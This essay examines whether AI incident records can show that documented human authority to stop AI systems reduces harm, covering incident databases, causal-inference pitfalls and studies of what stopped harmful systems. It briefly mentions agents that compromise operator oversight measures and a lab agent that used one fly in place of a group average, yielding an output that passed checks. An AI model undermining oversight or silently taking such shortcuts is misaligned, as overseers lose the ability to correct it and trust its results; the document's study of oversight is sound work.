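# What Observational Incident Data Can and Cannot Show About Human Oversight of AI

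## The argument from incident records and the terms it uses

Human oversight of AI is the monitoring of a running AI system by people who can intervene to prevent or limit harm. Often their power to intervene is written down. Documented human authority is a written record, such as a policy or permit, that names a person or role who may stop the system, overrule it or approve what it does. Volunteers, international bodies and regulators have built up records of AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Someone who compares incidents with and without documented authority may find that those with it look less severe. The argument from incident records concludes from this pattern that the authority made the AI safer.

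That conclusion is a causal claim, and the pattern is not enough to establish it, though it could still be true. Whether the pattern is good evidence for it depends on what other conditions hold.

Lawmakers are already writing rules for human oversight of AI. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 is called the AI Kill Switch Act. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. Most such rules are therefore still to be written, and whoever writes them will want to know whether powers to stop AI systems work.

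Many people expect to learn from incident reports whether human oversight of AI works. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They define a control incident to include cases where an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the measures its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, expects the resulting reports to give standards bodies some evidence about which precautions work, and insurers a better sense of which controls reduce risk. Researchers have also drawn lessons from incident reports. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists failures of human oversight among six mechanisms that lead from deployment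 to harm. But the claim that a control reduces risk is causal, and whether incident reports can support it depends a good deal on how people gathered them.

### What the records hold

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue run by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Its entries are based on press stories and public documents such as court filings. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. By September 2026, the front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed incident number 1697.

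The AI Incident Database's editors record allegations but do not adjudicate them, according to Atherton and McGregor (2026), *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. Each entry has a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters and four core fields: who built the system, who deployed it, whom it harmed or nearly harmed, and which systems were involved. No field records who could have stopped the incident. Researchers must look for that in the attached reports, which may well not include it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that only 48 of 962 incidents carried a tag for a response. Outsiders are unlikely to know a company's internal chain of command if the company has not even commented publicly on the incident.

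Severity is also missing from the core fields. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a review by Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), reports that several classification schemes exist for the database but none has been applied to all of it. MIT offers severity scores for the incidents in ten categories of harm, using a language model to produce them from the raw reports.

Which incidents enter the database depends heavily on who is looking for them. The contributor list of the AI Incident Database credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, and the next line credits anonymous contributors with 156. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that a cluster of entries from Kosovo came from his decision to work backwards through the local press there, and he warns readers not to treat the cluster as a measure of how often such harms occur.

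The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and far more automated record. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,700 entries in early November 2026, covering incidents as well as hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm). The articles come from a news service that processes over 150,000 a day, and language models sort them. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a language model also assigns each event a severity label based on three articles. The OECD does not independently verify the information and acknowledges that the entries probably cover only a subset of what happens worldwide. Because the system collects articles for only four days after an event, anything an inquiry discovers months later about who was in charge will usually come too late to affect the label.

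The monitor has one field that resembles a measure of oversight. It records each system's autonomy level, on a scale from "human-in-the-loop" to "human-out-of-the-loop". In October 2026 the monitor assigned "human-in-the-loop" to a fake picture of a Greek singer in hospital, where the human was presumably the person who made the fake. It assigned "human-out-of-the-loop" to Poland's purchase of military drones, which had harmed nobody. A researcher who correlated this field with severity would partly be comparing different kinds of events, such as hoaxes and drone purchases, rather than different levels of oversight.

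Under mandatory regimes, companies must report incidents whether or not journalists cover them. Under *Reporting Collisions*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, companies testing self-driving cars on public roads had ten days to report any collision that damaged property or injured or killed someone. The state rewrote its rules in April 2026 (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). For cars in regular deployment, the California DMV (2026) now asks for a five-day report, an update and a monthly report, all on one template. Its filing instructions also include a code for vehicle miles travelled, which has no counterpart in the press-based records.

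Incident records can be incomplete even when reporting is mandatory. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, orders named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if they receive notice of them, but sometimes they receive no notice, or receive it only weeks later. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes how Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks afterwards, and of one in Philadelphia when federal investigators contacted the company after a month. Several companies may also report the same crash with different values, and NHTSA tells users of the data that understanding such limitations is crucial. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has asked NHTSA to require standardised reporting of miles travelled.

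Newer laws extend mandatory reporting beyond cars. Sidhu and colleagues compare the EU AI Act, which sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting "serious incidents", with California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced models. New York has since adopted SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident". The EU definition covers only harm that occurred, not near misses, so the EU law may require no report when someone stops a system in time.

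### One deployment, two outcomes

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices, and one day the agent misreads an invoice and starts sending money to the wrong account. The company would lose £2,000 if a named clerk had written authority to halt payments, and £10,000 if nobody had that authority. These losses are the potential outcomes of this deployment. The causal effect of the authority is the difference between them, an £8,000 reduction in harm.

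Only one of the two figures is ever observed, because the clerk either had the authority that day or did not. Every study of the question therefore estimates the other figure, usually by looking at other deployments.

An association is an observable difference between groups of actual deployments. Imagine 200 firms with such an agent, each of which makes one bad payment. Half of the firms had capped the size of a single payment and lose £1,000 each, while the others lose £9,000 each. Suppose the clerk's authority has no causal effect in any firm, because the money has gone before anyone looks. But careful firms are more likely both to set a cap and to have written down who may halt payments.

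| | Firms with documented authority | Firms without it | Loss per firm, with or without authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment cap | 80 | 20 | £1,000 |
| No payment cap | 20 | 80 | £9,000 |
| Average loss | £2,600 | £7,400 | |

Firms with documented authority lose £4,800 less on average, but the authority has not saved any of them money. Carefulness is a common cause, or confounder. It leads a firm both to write down the clerk's authority and to adopt a cap, which reduces losses. The difference disappears if one compares only firms with a cap, but that requires knowing which firms had one.

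The same point holds generally, and a little arithmetic makes it exact. Write Y(1) for a deployment's loss with authority and Y(0) for its loss without. The observed difference between the two groups always equals the sum of two quantities:

- the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among the deployments that had authority, which is the causal effect for them;
- the average of Y(0) among the deployments that had authority, minus the average of Y(0) among those that did not.

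The second quantity is the gap that would have existed even if nobody had had authority. In the invoice example, the causal effect is zero and the gap is £2,600 − £7,400 = −£4,800, so the gap accounts for the whole difference. An incident record can supply at most the sum of the effect and the gap, and dividing that sum between them requires information from outside the record.

Selection bias can also make incident records misleading. Unlike confounding, it arises when cases enter the data in a way that depends on oversight and on harm. Suppose that no firm in the example has a cap, every unhalted payment costs £9,000, and the clerks in the 100 firms with authority catch half of the bad payments before any money leaves. If the press reports only actual losses, the record will contain 50 incidents with authority and 100 without, all at £9,000. Severity will look identical in the two groups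 even though authority has halved the total loss. Selection bias hides a benefit in this case, but it can also create a false one, for instance if firms with written procedures report their small mishaps while mishaps at other firms come to light only when they are large.

The comparison in the halted-payments story needs a denominator, the number of deployments, decisions or miles from which the incidents arose. Averaged over the 100 firms in each group, the losses are £4,500 per firm with authority and £9,000 per firm without. Aviation has such denominators. The AI Incident Database, in its discussion of what counts as an incident, cites an 81-fold fall in air deaths since 1970, a figure that makes sense only because it is per passenger mile. The database has no denominator for its own entries, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present its counts as comparative safety rates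 without one.

### Four premises

With these terms the inference can be written out in full. It starts from the observation that recorded incidents with documented human authority are less severe, and it ends with the claim that the authority reduced the harm. In between it needs four premises:

1. The record is right about who had authority.
2. Recorded severity measures the harm that oversight is meant to reduce.
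3. The recorded incidents can stand in for all deployments.
4. The deployments compared are otherwise alike.

If chance is ruled out, these assumptions would be enough. If one of them is false, the pattern is weaker evidence or no evidence at all, though the authority may still have been useful.

Errors about who had authority put deployments in the wrong group. If the errors are random, they will mostly make a real difference between the groups look smaller. Errors that depend on the outcome are worse. A serious accident may lead to an inquiry, which may find that nobody clearly had the power to stop the system, even if the company's policy gave someone that power. After a trivial accident, nobody checks, and the policy is recorded as written. Documented authority would then be associated with milder outcomes even if real authority were equally common in serious and trivial accidents.

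A sound comparison can still give an irrelevant answer if it uses a poor measure of severity. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) regard uncertainty about the extent and severity of harm as unavoidable in incident reporting. One of their cases is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is hard to say when the harm began or ended, or whether the scandal is one incident or one per family. An official with the power to suspend such a system would mainly have reduced the number of families affected, which a scale that graded the injury to a typical family would not measure.

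Whether recorded incidents can represent all deployments depends on the database's inclusion rules, some of which bear directly on oversight. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. This qualifies for the database as a near harm. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not qualify. The database therefore includes harmless events when a person intervened but tends to leave them out when a built-in safeguard did the same job. This alone would link human intervention to mild outcomes in the data. It would also link documented authority to mild outcomes wherever the people who intervene have written authority to do so.

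Reporting also tends to bias the record in the opposite direction, making oversight look less effective than it is. Perez, who coded some 1,400 of the database's incidents for what stopped the system, points out that a stop is less likely to be reported if it quietly averted the harm. A record limited to realised harm, as under the EU definition, would leave out the cases where oversight fully succeeded but keep its failures, so the same authority could look worthless there and valuable in a different record.

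Differences between deployments create the same problem as the payment cap, and adding a denominator does not solve it. California's testing permits distinguish cars with a human test driver from driverless ones, so its collision reports come closer than most records to showing whether somebody was in a position to intervene. But companies generally test with a driver first and remove the driver once the cars perform well. The driverless cars may then be better cars, driving on different streets, so a comparison of collision severity would mix the driver's effect with improvements in the software. The bias could go in either direction. Organisations may reserve their closest supervision for the systems they judge most dangerous (confounding by indication), which would make supervision look harmful. It would look protective if well-run organisations have both more paperwork and fewer bad accidents,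 as they probably do. Both biases can affect the same set of incidents, and comparing the average severity in each group will not show which is larger.

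## What counts as documented human authority

The argument from incident records needs the record to be right about who had authority. This is harder than it sounds, because an entry such as "a human was in charge" can refer to at least five different facts. For the clerk who watches an agent pay invoices, they would be:

| | In the clerk's case | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority on paper | Company policy lets her halt payments | The policy, dated before the incident |
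| Technical means | Her halt button works before the money leaves | A test of the button |
| Information | Her screen shows that the account number has changed | The screen as it looked that day |
| Attention | She is at her desk and looking | Rotas, workload, a log of what she opened |
| Intervention | She presses the button | The system's log |

Any of these facts can easily be true without the others. The clerk may have written authority, but her button may take effect only after the bank has released the money. An engineer whom no policy mentions may be able to shut the server down in seconds. Strictly, documented human authority is only the policy, but people who say that oversight reduced the harm are usually thinking of the other four facts too.

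An actual intervention is a poor measure of human authority, even though it looks like the best evidence of it, because people with the power to halt a system use it only when they think something has gone wrong. Comparing incidents that somebody halted with those that nobody halted would show whether halting helps, which it surely often does, but not whether giving people the power to halt makes them halt often enough to matter.

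### Approving each decision or supervising from outside

Records also merge two different jobs. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates them by what happens if the person does nothing. If the agent cannot pay an invoice until the clerk approves it, she is a necessary step in every payment, and no payments go out while she is off sick. Baum and Laux call this role a "gate", or a human in the loop. If the agent instead pays after ten minutes unless she objects, she supervises from outside, and every payment goes through in her absence. They call this role a "switch", or a human on the loop. A well-known scale of automation obscures this difference by putting the two arrangements on neighbouring levels, as if one were just slightly more automated than the other.

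Placing a person inside or outside a process does not guarantee that they exercise judgement. A clerk who approves every payment unread is still a gate, since each payment needs her click, but Baum and Laux do not count her as an overseer. To qualify, she would have to be prepared to monitor the system and able to step in and substantially reduce the risk. They conclude that a well-prepared person outside the process may protect people better than a perfunctory approver inside it. Such a person may watch all day and rightly do nothing, and an incident record will then contain no trace of her, even though she would have stopped a bad output.

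One system can combine several oversight arrangements. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency before anyone could intervene. A person can influence the braking only by adjusting the settings beforehand. A researcher coding whether this car "has human oversight" could defend either answer. The question makes sense only for a particular decision, so a braking failure and a wrong turn in the same car may need different codes.

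### Four conditions for effective oversight

What would the clerk need in order to be of any use? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and propose four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores her instructions by default.
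- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to pick an action that would reduce it. She does not need perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control.** She can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can remove this, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who must both correct an algorithm's unfairness and invite only the strongest-looking candidates may have conflicting aims.

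An overseer is effective under this definition if and only if she meets all four conditions, though Sterz and colleagues add that effectiveness comes in degrees and that the degree required depends on the setting. The first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility for the outcome.

Written authority is not on the list, but it matters indirectly. For instance, colleagues will carry out an order to stop if they know who may give it. Written authority can also come with duties that make it less useful. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may leave a bad output alone if they expect to have trouble explaining the override.

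Such conditions can separate deployments with real authority from those without it only if researchers can check the conditions without looking at the harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assesses the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is a sensible goal for someone designing oversight, but using it to label deployments would be circular, because those with "effective oversight" would have less harm by definition.

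*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check human oversight in advance. An auditor can use a checklist that covers, for example, whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained. This is cheap, but it risks assuming that the oversight works. Researchers can instead have overseers monitor a system for a set period and count how many faulty outputs they catch. This measures something much closer to real authority, but it is expensive and the result may not apply to another workplace. Incident records usually provide less information about oversight than even the checklist would.

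### Whether paper authority is empty

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that they give a false sense of security. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Nominal human involvement satisfies the letter of such a rule, so an agency can comply by having an official sign whatever the algorithm produces. Seven require "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely.

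Green's larger complaint is about people who do have the power to overrule the algorithm. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges did overrule risk scores, but often to detain defendants the tool had recommended for release. But Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

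People overseeing AI agents often lack the information they need to intervene. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that a pause button does not help users who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. They cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Anyone auditing the answer would have had to read 7,230 words. In a biology laboratory they studied, an agent that was supposed to average the speeds of a group of flies used a single fly to represent them all. The result happened to fall within the permitted error, so a scientist who checked only the output would have accepted it.

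Reviewers' attention is also limited. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, which is under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. A university that ran its exams this way could truthfully document that a qualified person had reviewed the grades, even if that person had too little time to check them properly.

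Some of these complaints show that the record has mislabelled a deployment, as when the stop button is broken or the reviewer has no time. But if a judge has the power, the information and the time, and still overrules the algorithm badly, the label is correct and the authority did not help. Moving such cases into the "no authority" group would remove failures of oversight from the group being assessed and make oversight look better than it is. Green's evidence on judges therefore counts less against the record's accuracy than against the conclusion that authority reduces harm. It may not apply to every kind of authority, because a judge has to predict better than a statistical tool, while a clerk may only have to notice that a supplier's bank account changed yesterday.

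Defenders of documented authority usually argue that people cannot exercise a power they have not been given. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight does not arise incidentally and that organisations must explicitly assign people to it. Despite their doubts, Passi and Singh advise that companies using agents should assign oversight, along with the time, training, authority and expertise to act. The EU AI Act likewise refers to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned".

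This reply seems right about organised oversight, but it goes too far if it means that people never act without written authority. A worker who cuts the power to a dangerous robot may have none. So the document is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a rescue. It probably makes a rescue more likely, because it lets a person know that the job is hers and lets her colleagues know that they should obey her. How much more likely is an empirical question, and will depend on what else the organisation provides.

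### One label for many treatments

Even if every label in the record were accurate, it would still be unclear what "has oversight" means as a cause. Its effect is well defined only if both potential outcomes, with and without oversight, are well defined. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, a paper on medical statistics, calls this requirement consistency. The treatment must have a single meaning, and how someone delivers it must not affect the outcome. Otherwise, researchers end up comparing "different treatments under the same label".

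The standard example, from the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman, is that obese people can lose weight through exercise or liposuction, and the effect on their mortality may differ. "The effect of obesity" is therefore ambiguous. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives an example closer to oversight, in which "starting breastfeeding" covers both mothers who continue for three months and mothers who soon stop. Similarly, "adopting an oversight policy" covers both firms that staff the role for years and firms that forget about it.

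In the invoice case, suppose the misdirected payment costs £10,000 if nobody oversees the agent. Approval of every payment would cut the loss to zero, a power to halt would cut it to £2,000, and a weekly review of the logs would leave it at £10,000, although the review might prevent the next one. If a third of the firms with oversight use each version, oversight saves £6,000 on average. If eight in ten use the weekly review and one in ten uses each of the others, it saves £1,800. Neither average would help a regulator much, because firms told to "have oversight" might well choose the weekly review, the cheapest version, which would save nothing on this payment.

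A better question would specify the intervention. For example, what happens if, from the first day of deployment, a trained employee can use a tested button to halt any payment over £1,000 whenever the agent is running, compared with the same deployment without that employee? This question is narrower than what most people want to know, but it can be answered.

Some epidemiologists think this requirement goes too far. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that it would stop researchers from treating states such as obesity or high blood pressure as causes, which would depart from a historically successful practice. The objection has some force, since a crude association can show researchers where to look. It has less force for writing rules, because a rule has to require something specific. The requirement is also milder than it may appear. According to *Toward New Directions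 in Human Biology*, versions of a treatment may differ as long as the differences do not meaningfully change its effect, so a stop button's colour can vary, but not whether it works before the money leaves.

### How mislabelling distorts a comparison

Now let the treatment be well defined, and call it real authority. Suppose severe harm occurs in 10% of deployments without real authority and in 5% of those with it, a ratio of 0.50. The researcher sees only the paperwork. Of the deployments with documented authority, 30% have it in name only. Of the undocumented ones, 20% have real authority anyway, perhaps because of an engineer who knows how to shut the system down. If these errors are otherwise unrelated to harm, the observed rates are:

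- documented: 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% = 6.5%
- undocumented: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 10% = 9%

The observed ratio is 0.72, so documented authority appears to reduce severe harm by 28%, although real authority halves it. The difference between the groups falls from 5 percentage points to 2.5. In general, the true difference shrinks by a factor of one minus the two error shares, here 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5. Dividing the observed difference by that factor gives the true difference. Incident records do not contain the error shares, but an audit of a sample of deployments could estimate them.

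Drug research has the same problem, because pharmacy records show who collected a drug but not who took it. In *Drug exposure misclassification in pharmacoepidemiology*, Hempenius, Groenwold and colleagues (2021) simulated such errors for a drug that doubles the risk of an outcome and is taken by a tenth of patients. The risk ratio fell from 2.0 to 1.75 when a quarter of the recorded users did not take the drug, but only to 1.95 when the database missed a quarter of the real users, because they made up a small share of the people recorded as non-users. By analogy, if real authority over an AI system is rare, failing to record an engineer who has it would bias an estimate of its effect less than recording a stop button that does not work.

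The EU food safety agency's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* acknowledges exceptions to the rule that random errors make an effect look smaller. *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust*, a critical review, notes that random errors can exaggerate a risk when there are more than two categories, especially if the errors move cases between categories that are not adjacent. This could happen in a study that sorted deployments into "no authority", "power to halt" and "approval of every decision".

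Another exception arises when researchers compare whole groups, such as industries. In this example, the true severe-harm rates are still 10% without real authority and 5% with it, and 80% of deployments in one industry have real authority, compared with 20% in another. The industries' severe-harm rates are then 6% and 9%. If the paperwork is wrong for a fifth of the deployments with real authority and a fifth of those without it, the documented shares become 68% and 32%. The 3-point difference in harm now corresponds to a 36-point difference in authority instead of a 60-point one, so full authority appears to prevent 8.3 percentage points of severe harm, when the true figure is 5. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains this mechanism and reports that some call it one of the most significant problems with such comparisons.

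### When the error depends on the harm

The 0.72 helps the argument only if the labelling errors are unrelated to severity. In that case, mislabelling would hide part of the benefit, and the true benefit would be larger than the one in the data. But in incident records the errors probably are related to severity. An inquiry into a death may find that the named supervisor had left the company, which nobody would check after a small loss.

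Suppose authority has no effect. Of 1,000 deployments, 500 have documented authority and 500 do not, and severe harm occurs in 50 deployments (10%) in each group. As before, 30% of the documented authority is nominal. Investigators discover this only after severe harm, and move those 15 deployments to the "no authority" group. The recorded rate of severe harm is now 7.2% with authority (35 of 485) and 12.6% without it (65 of 515), a ratio of 0.57. Authority therefore looks more protective than it did in the earlier example, where it halved severe harm.

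Hempenius and colleagues found a much smaller distortion when errors depended on a risk factor. With 20% of one subgroup mislabelled and 40% of the other, a drug with no effect showed a risk ratio of 0.95, and they concluded that differences in error rates need to be fairly large to matter clinically. But their simulated errors depended on a patient characteristic that was only related to the outcome, whereas in an incident record the outcome can directly determine how thoroughly anyone investigates.

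Closer investigation of severe cases can also make authority look harmful if researchers code missing information as "no authority". A press-based record may omit who could have stopped a system only because the journalist did not ask or the company did not answer. Take the same 1,000 deployments, again with no true effect, and suppose that the documents come to light in 80% of severe cases, through court filings and inquiries, but in only 40% of the others. Coding the missing information as "no authority" gives 40 severe cases among 220 deployments with authority (18%) and 60 among 780 coded as having none (8%). Companies with the power to stop their systems would appear to have more than twice the rate of severe harm.

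When a report has no information about human authority, the case needs a third code, "unknown", separate from a finding that nobody had authority. This code alone does not make the comparison reliable. If researchers drop the unknown cases, they keep the ones that somebody investigated, which are disproportionately severe. Two people reading the same press story may also disagree about whether it implies any authority, so agreement between coders matters in studies such as Perez's.

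Company documents can also be unreliable, especially those written after the incident. Langer and colleagues warn that in hindsight a company could justify almost any oversight arrangement as the best possible one. Staff can also record a safeguard as used when they skipped it, as has happened with surgical checklists. The safest label would come from documents and tests that predate the incident, coded by someone who does not know the outcome.

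## What studies of incident records have found

A direct test of the argument would compare the severity of incidents at deployments with documented human authority and at similar deployments without it. No published study appears to do this for AI. The closest studies measure either something broader than authority or something other than severity.

### Firms with more controls report smaller losses

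Infosys, a technology services company, has published figures that closely resemble the claim under test. In March and April 2025, it surveyed 1,500 senior executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, and 95% reported at least one kind of problematic AI incident in the previous two years. According to Infosys' *Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era*, the companies with the fullest controls had 39% lower financial losses from AI incidents, and their incidents were 18% less severe on average.

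Only 25 companies, under 2% of the sample, had the fullest controls. Almost all the others had some controls, and just nine had hardly any, so the comparison is little help in judging the effect of having no controls at all. With only 25 companies, a single large loss could also change the average substantially. The average company in the survey lost about $800,000 over two years. If the 25 companies lost 39% less than that on average, one further loss of $7.8 million at any of them would have eliminated the difference.

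Infosys does not make clear what the 39% measures. It variously describes the leaders' advantage as lower losses, lower costs per incident, and lower incident costs per AI initiative. These measures can give different results, since a company with many small incidents could have low costs per incident but high total losses.

The severity figure comes from the executives' own ratings. Almost 40% of those whose company had suffered damage chose one of the top two ratings, which Infosys defined as damage that threatened the company's existence. Yet financial losses came to only about 8% of AI spending, and Infosys notes that the actual impact was often limited. The ratings may partly reflect alarm, or worry about reputation. They also measure harm to the company rather than to its customers or the public. The survey asked executives about their company's controls as well as its damage, so executives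 who were proud of those controls might have rated the damage as less severe.

Human oversight was a small part of what Infosys scored. One question listed it among seven safety measures, and a company needed five to do well, so it could do well on that question without any human oversight. Other questions covered explainability, copyright, data audits and the environmental impact of AI. Even if all these practices together did reduce severity by 18%, the survey cannot show how much of the reduction came from people with the power to stop a system.

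The methods appendix describes no adjustment for a company's size, industry or number of AI projects, although Infosys uses such differences to explain an unwelcome result. Companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI had 16% higher losses than those with smaller teams, and their incidents tended to be more severe. Infosys argues that the teams are not to blame, because companies with larger teams run more AI projects and detect more of their incidents. This is reasonable, but it applies equally to the 25 leaders, who may also differ from other companies in what they deploy and what they notice. Infosys concludes that good practice can reduce the severity of damage, although its appendix describes the results as correlations with several possible explanations.

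Infosys also has a commercial interest in the result, because it devised the benchmark that defines a leader and sells consulting to help clients become one. The figures may still be right, but that interest is a reason to want more detail than Infosys has published.

### What stopped harmful systems

Perez asked a narrower question, with a much more transparent design: what, if anything, stopped the system? The study starts from the 1,480 incidents in the AI Incident Database in May 2026. Perez set aside 80 of them to develop the coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. Both models read the same evidence, which included up to eight reports per incident. Perez then settled their disagreements under a procedure registered in advance, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. That left 1,213:

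| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A company or other private body withdrew it | 76 |
| A government or agency ordered a halt | 58 |
| A court ordered a halt | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A built-in technical cutoff | 32 |

So nothing stopped the system in 80% of the incidents, and only 32 of the 241 stops came from anything like a kill switch.

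The models also classified incidents by whether a stop would have been possible. In the final coding, no incident was classified as impossible to stop even in principle. In 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority for it and 126 lacked the technology.

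Perez uses "authority" to mean a legal or institutional power to make a stop happen, which might belong to a court or a regulator. American courts, for example, used COMPAS, a tool that scored defendants' risk of reoffending, for years while no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it. Under this definition, a company could appear among the 506 even if a clerk there had written permission to switch its system off. The 506 are therefore not necessarily evidence that more authority in the everyday sense would have reduced the harm. The two models' answers often differed for companies that were able to stop their own system but had no legal duty to do so.

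A coding convention also contributes to the 506. Perez instructed the models to treat deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as lacking legal authority, reasoning that the main gap was the lack of a duty to take the content down. Claude cited this rule in its explanations for 331 of the 506 cases. The pattern reverses for physical harm, where technology was missing in 51 of 64 cases. Technology was also missing in 30 of 35 cases involving agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with limited supervision. In this record, then, the systems that people most want to be able to switch off usually lacked a suitable way to do so.

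The data also cannot show how often people use the authority they have. Perez's totals imply that a stop was available in 580 incidents and that someone used it in 238 of them, or 41%. This figure is hard to interpret as a success rate because of how the incidents were coded. When somebody stopped a system, a stop was obviously available, but when nobody did, the models had to infer from press reports whether anyone could have. The database also probably misses many stops that prevented harm without attracting attention.

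Systems with more autonomy were stopped more often. A stop occurred in 18% of the 883 incidents involving non-agentic tools, 23% of the 210 involving systems that assist a human decision, and 32% of the 120 involving agentic systems. The odds of a stop (incidents with a stop divided by incidents without one) were 0.21 for non-agentic tools and 0.46 for agentic systems, an odds ratio of about 2.2. Holding the type of harm constant raises the ratio to about 3.1, because agentic incidents more often involve physical safety, where stops were rarer at a given level of autonomy.

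This result does not count against close supervision, though someone who thinks supervision makes stopping easier might have expected the opposite. Perez suggests that institutions may be warier of autonomous machines, or that the machines may really be more dangerous, and says the evidence cannot distinguish between the two. Another possible explanation is that a self-driving car keeps driving after a mistake and can still be stopped, whereas a false statement may have done its damage by the time anyone notices it.

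Some of these findings are more reliable than others. Before Perez settled any disagreements, the models agreed in 80% of incidents on what, if anything, had stopped the system (Cohen's kappa 0.46), and in 60% on whether a stop was feasible (kappa 0.32). Kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. These values are low partly because most incidents fall into one category. Perez also re-examined 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five. The finding that most recorded incidents involve no stop still holds, with a share of 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. The division between missing authority and missing technology depends much more on the coding rules, and Perez warns that the autonomy result rests on the least reliable codes.

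Perez recorded what kind of harm occurred but not how bad it was, so these findings don't cover severity. Adding severity scores and comparing stopped with unstopped incidents would introduce a problem of reverse causation, because severe harm often causes the stop. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two fatal crashes. Perez counts both as stops. A security robot that bruised a child in a shopping mall counts as unstopped because it resumed its patrol, although the mall docked its robots within days. In these three cases, the stopped systems had caused more deaths, but stopping them may well have prevented others.

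Reverse causation would also affect any attempt to judge from press coverage how well responses to incidents work. Serious incidents probably attract more responses, so a simple correlation could make the responses look harmful. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three incident repositories and classified the responses reported in 6,893 of them, including restrictions, lawsuits and compensation. They state that their classification does not show whether a response reduced harm, or even whether anyone carried it out.

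### Incidents in which oversight failed

CSET examined how deployed systems came to cause harm. It identified six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents in the AI Incident Database, then checked them against a random sample of 200. Three of the mechanisms are intentional: systems designed to harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but causes harm because of where someone deployed it. AI failures were the most common, occurring in 89 of the 200 sampled incidents. An incident can involve more than one mechanism.

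Some oversight failures happened even though people had clear formal authority to reject a system's output. ETS, a testing company, used voice recognition to detect cheating on an English test that immigrants to the United Kingdom could take for their visas. Two members of staff had to agree before a flagged test counted as invalid. The software flagged 97% of the recordings, a rate that should have raised suspicion, yet the reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid. The British government then cancelled visas and began deportations. In another case, American doctors could legally depart from a tool's score for a patient's risk of opioid misuse, but many feared losing their licences if they seemed to prescribe too much.

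Such cases confirm that documented authority is not sufficient, but they do not show that it has no effect. Judging the ETS reviewers' effect requires a comparison with the same software and no reviewers. If ETS had treated every flagged test as invalid, nearly all the test-takers could have lost their visas, rather than roughly half. The reviewers may therefore have reduced the harm considerably while still doing their job very badly. CSET had no reason to estimate this reduction, because its aim was to describe how harm happens.

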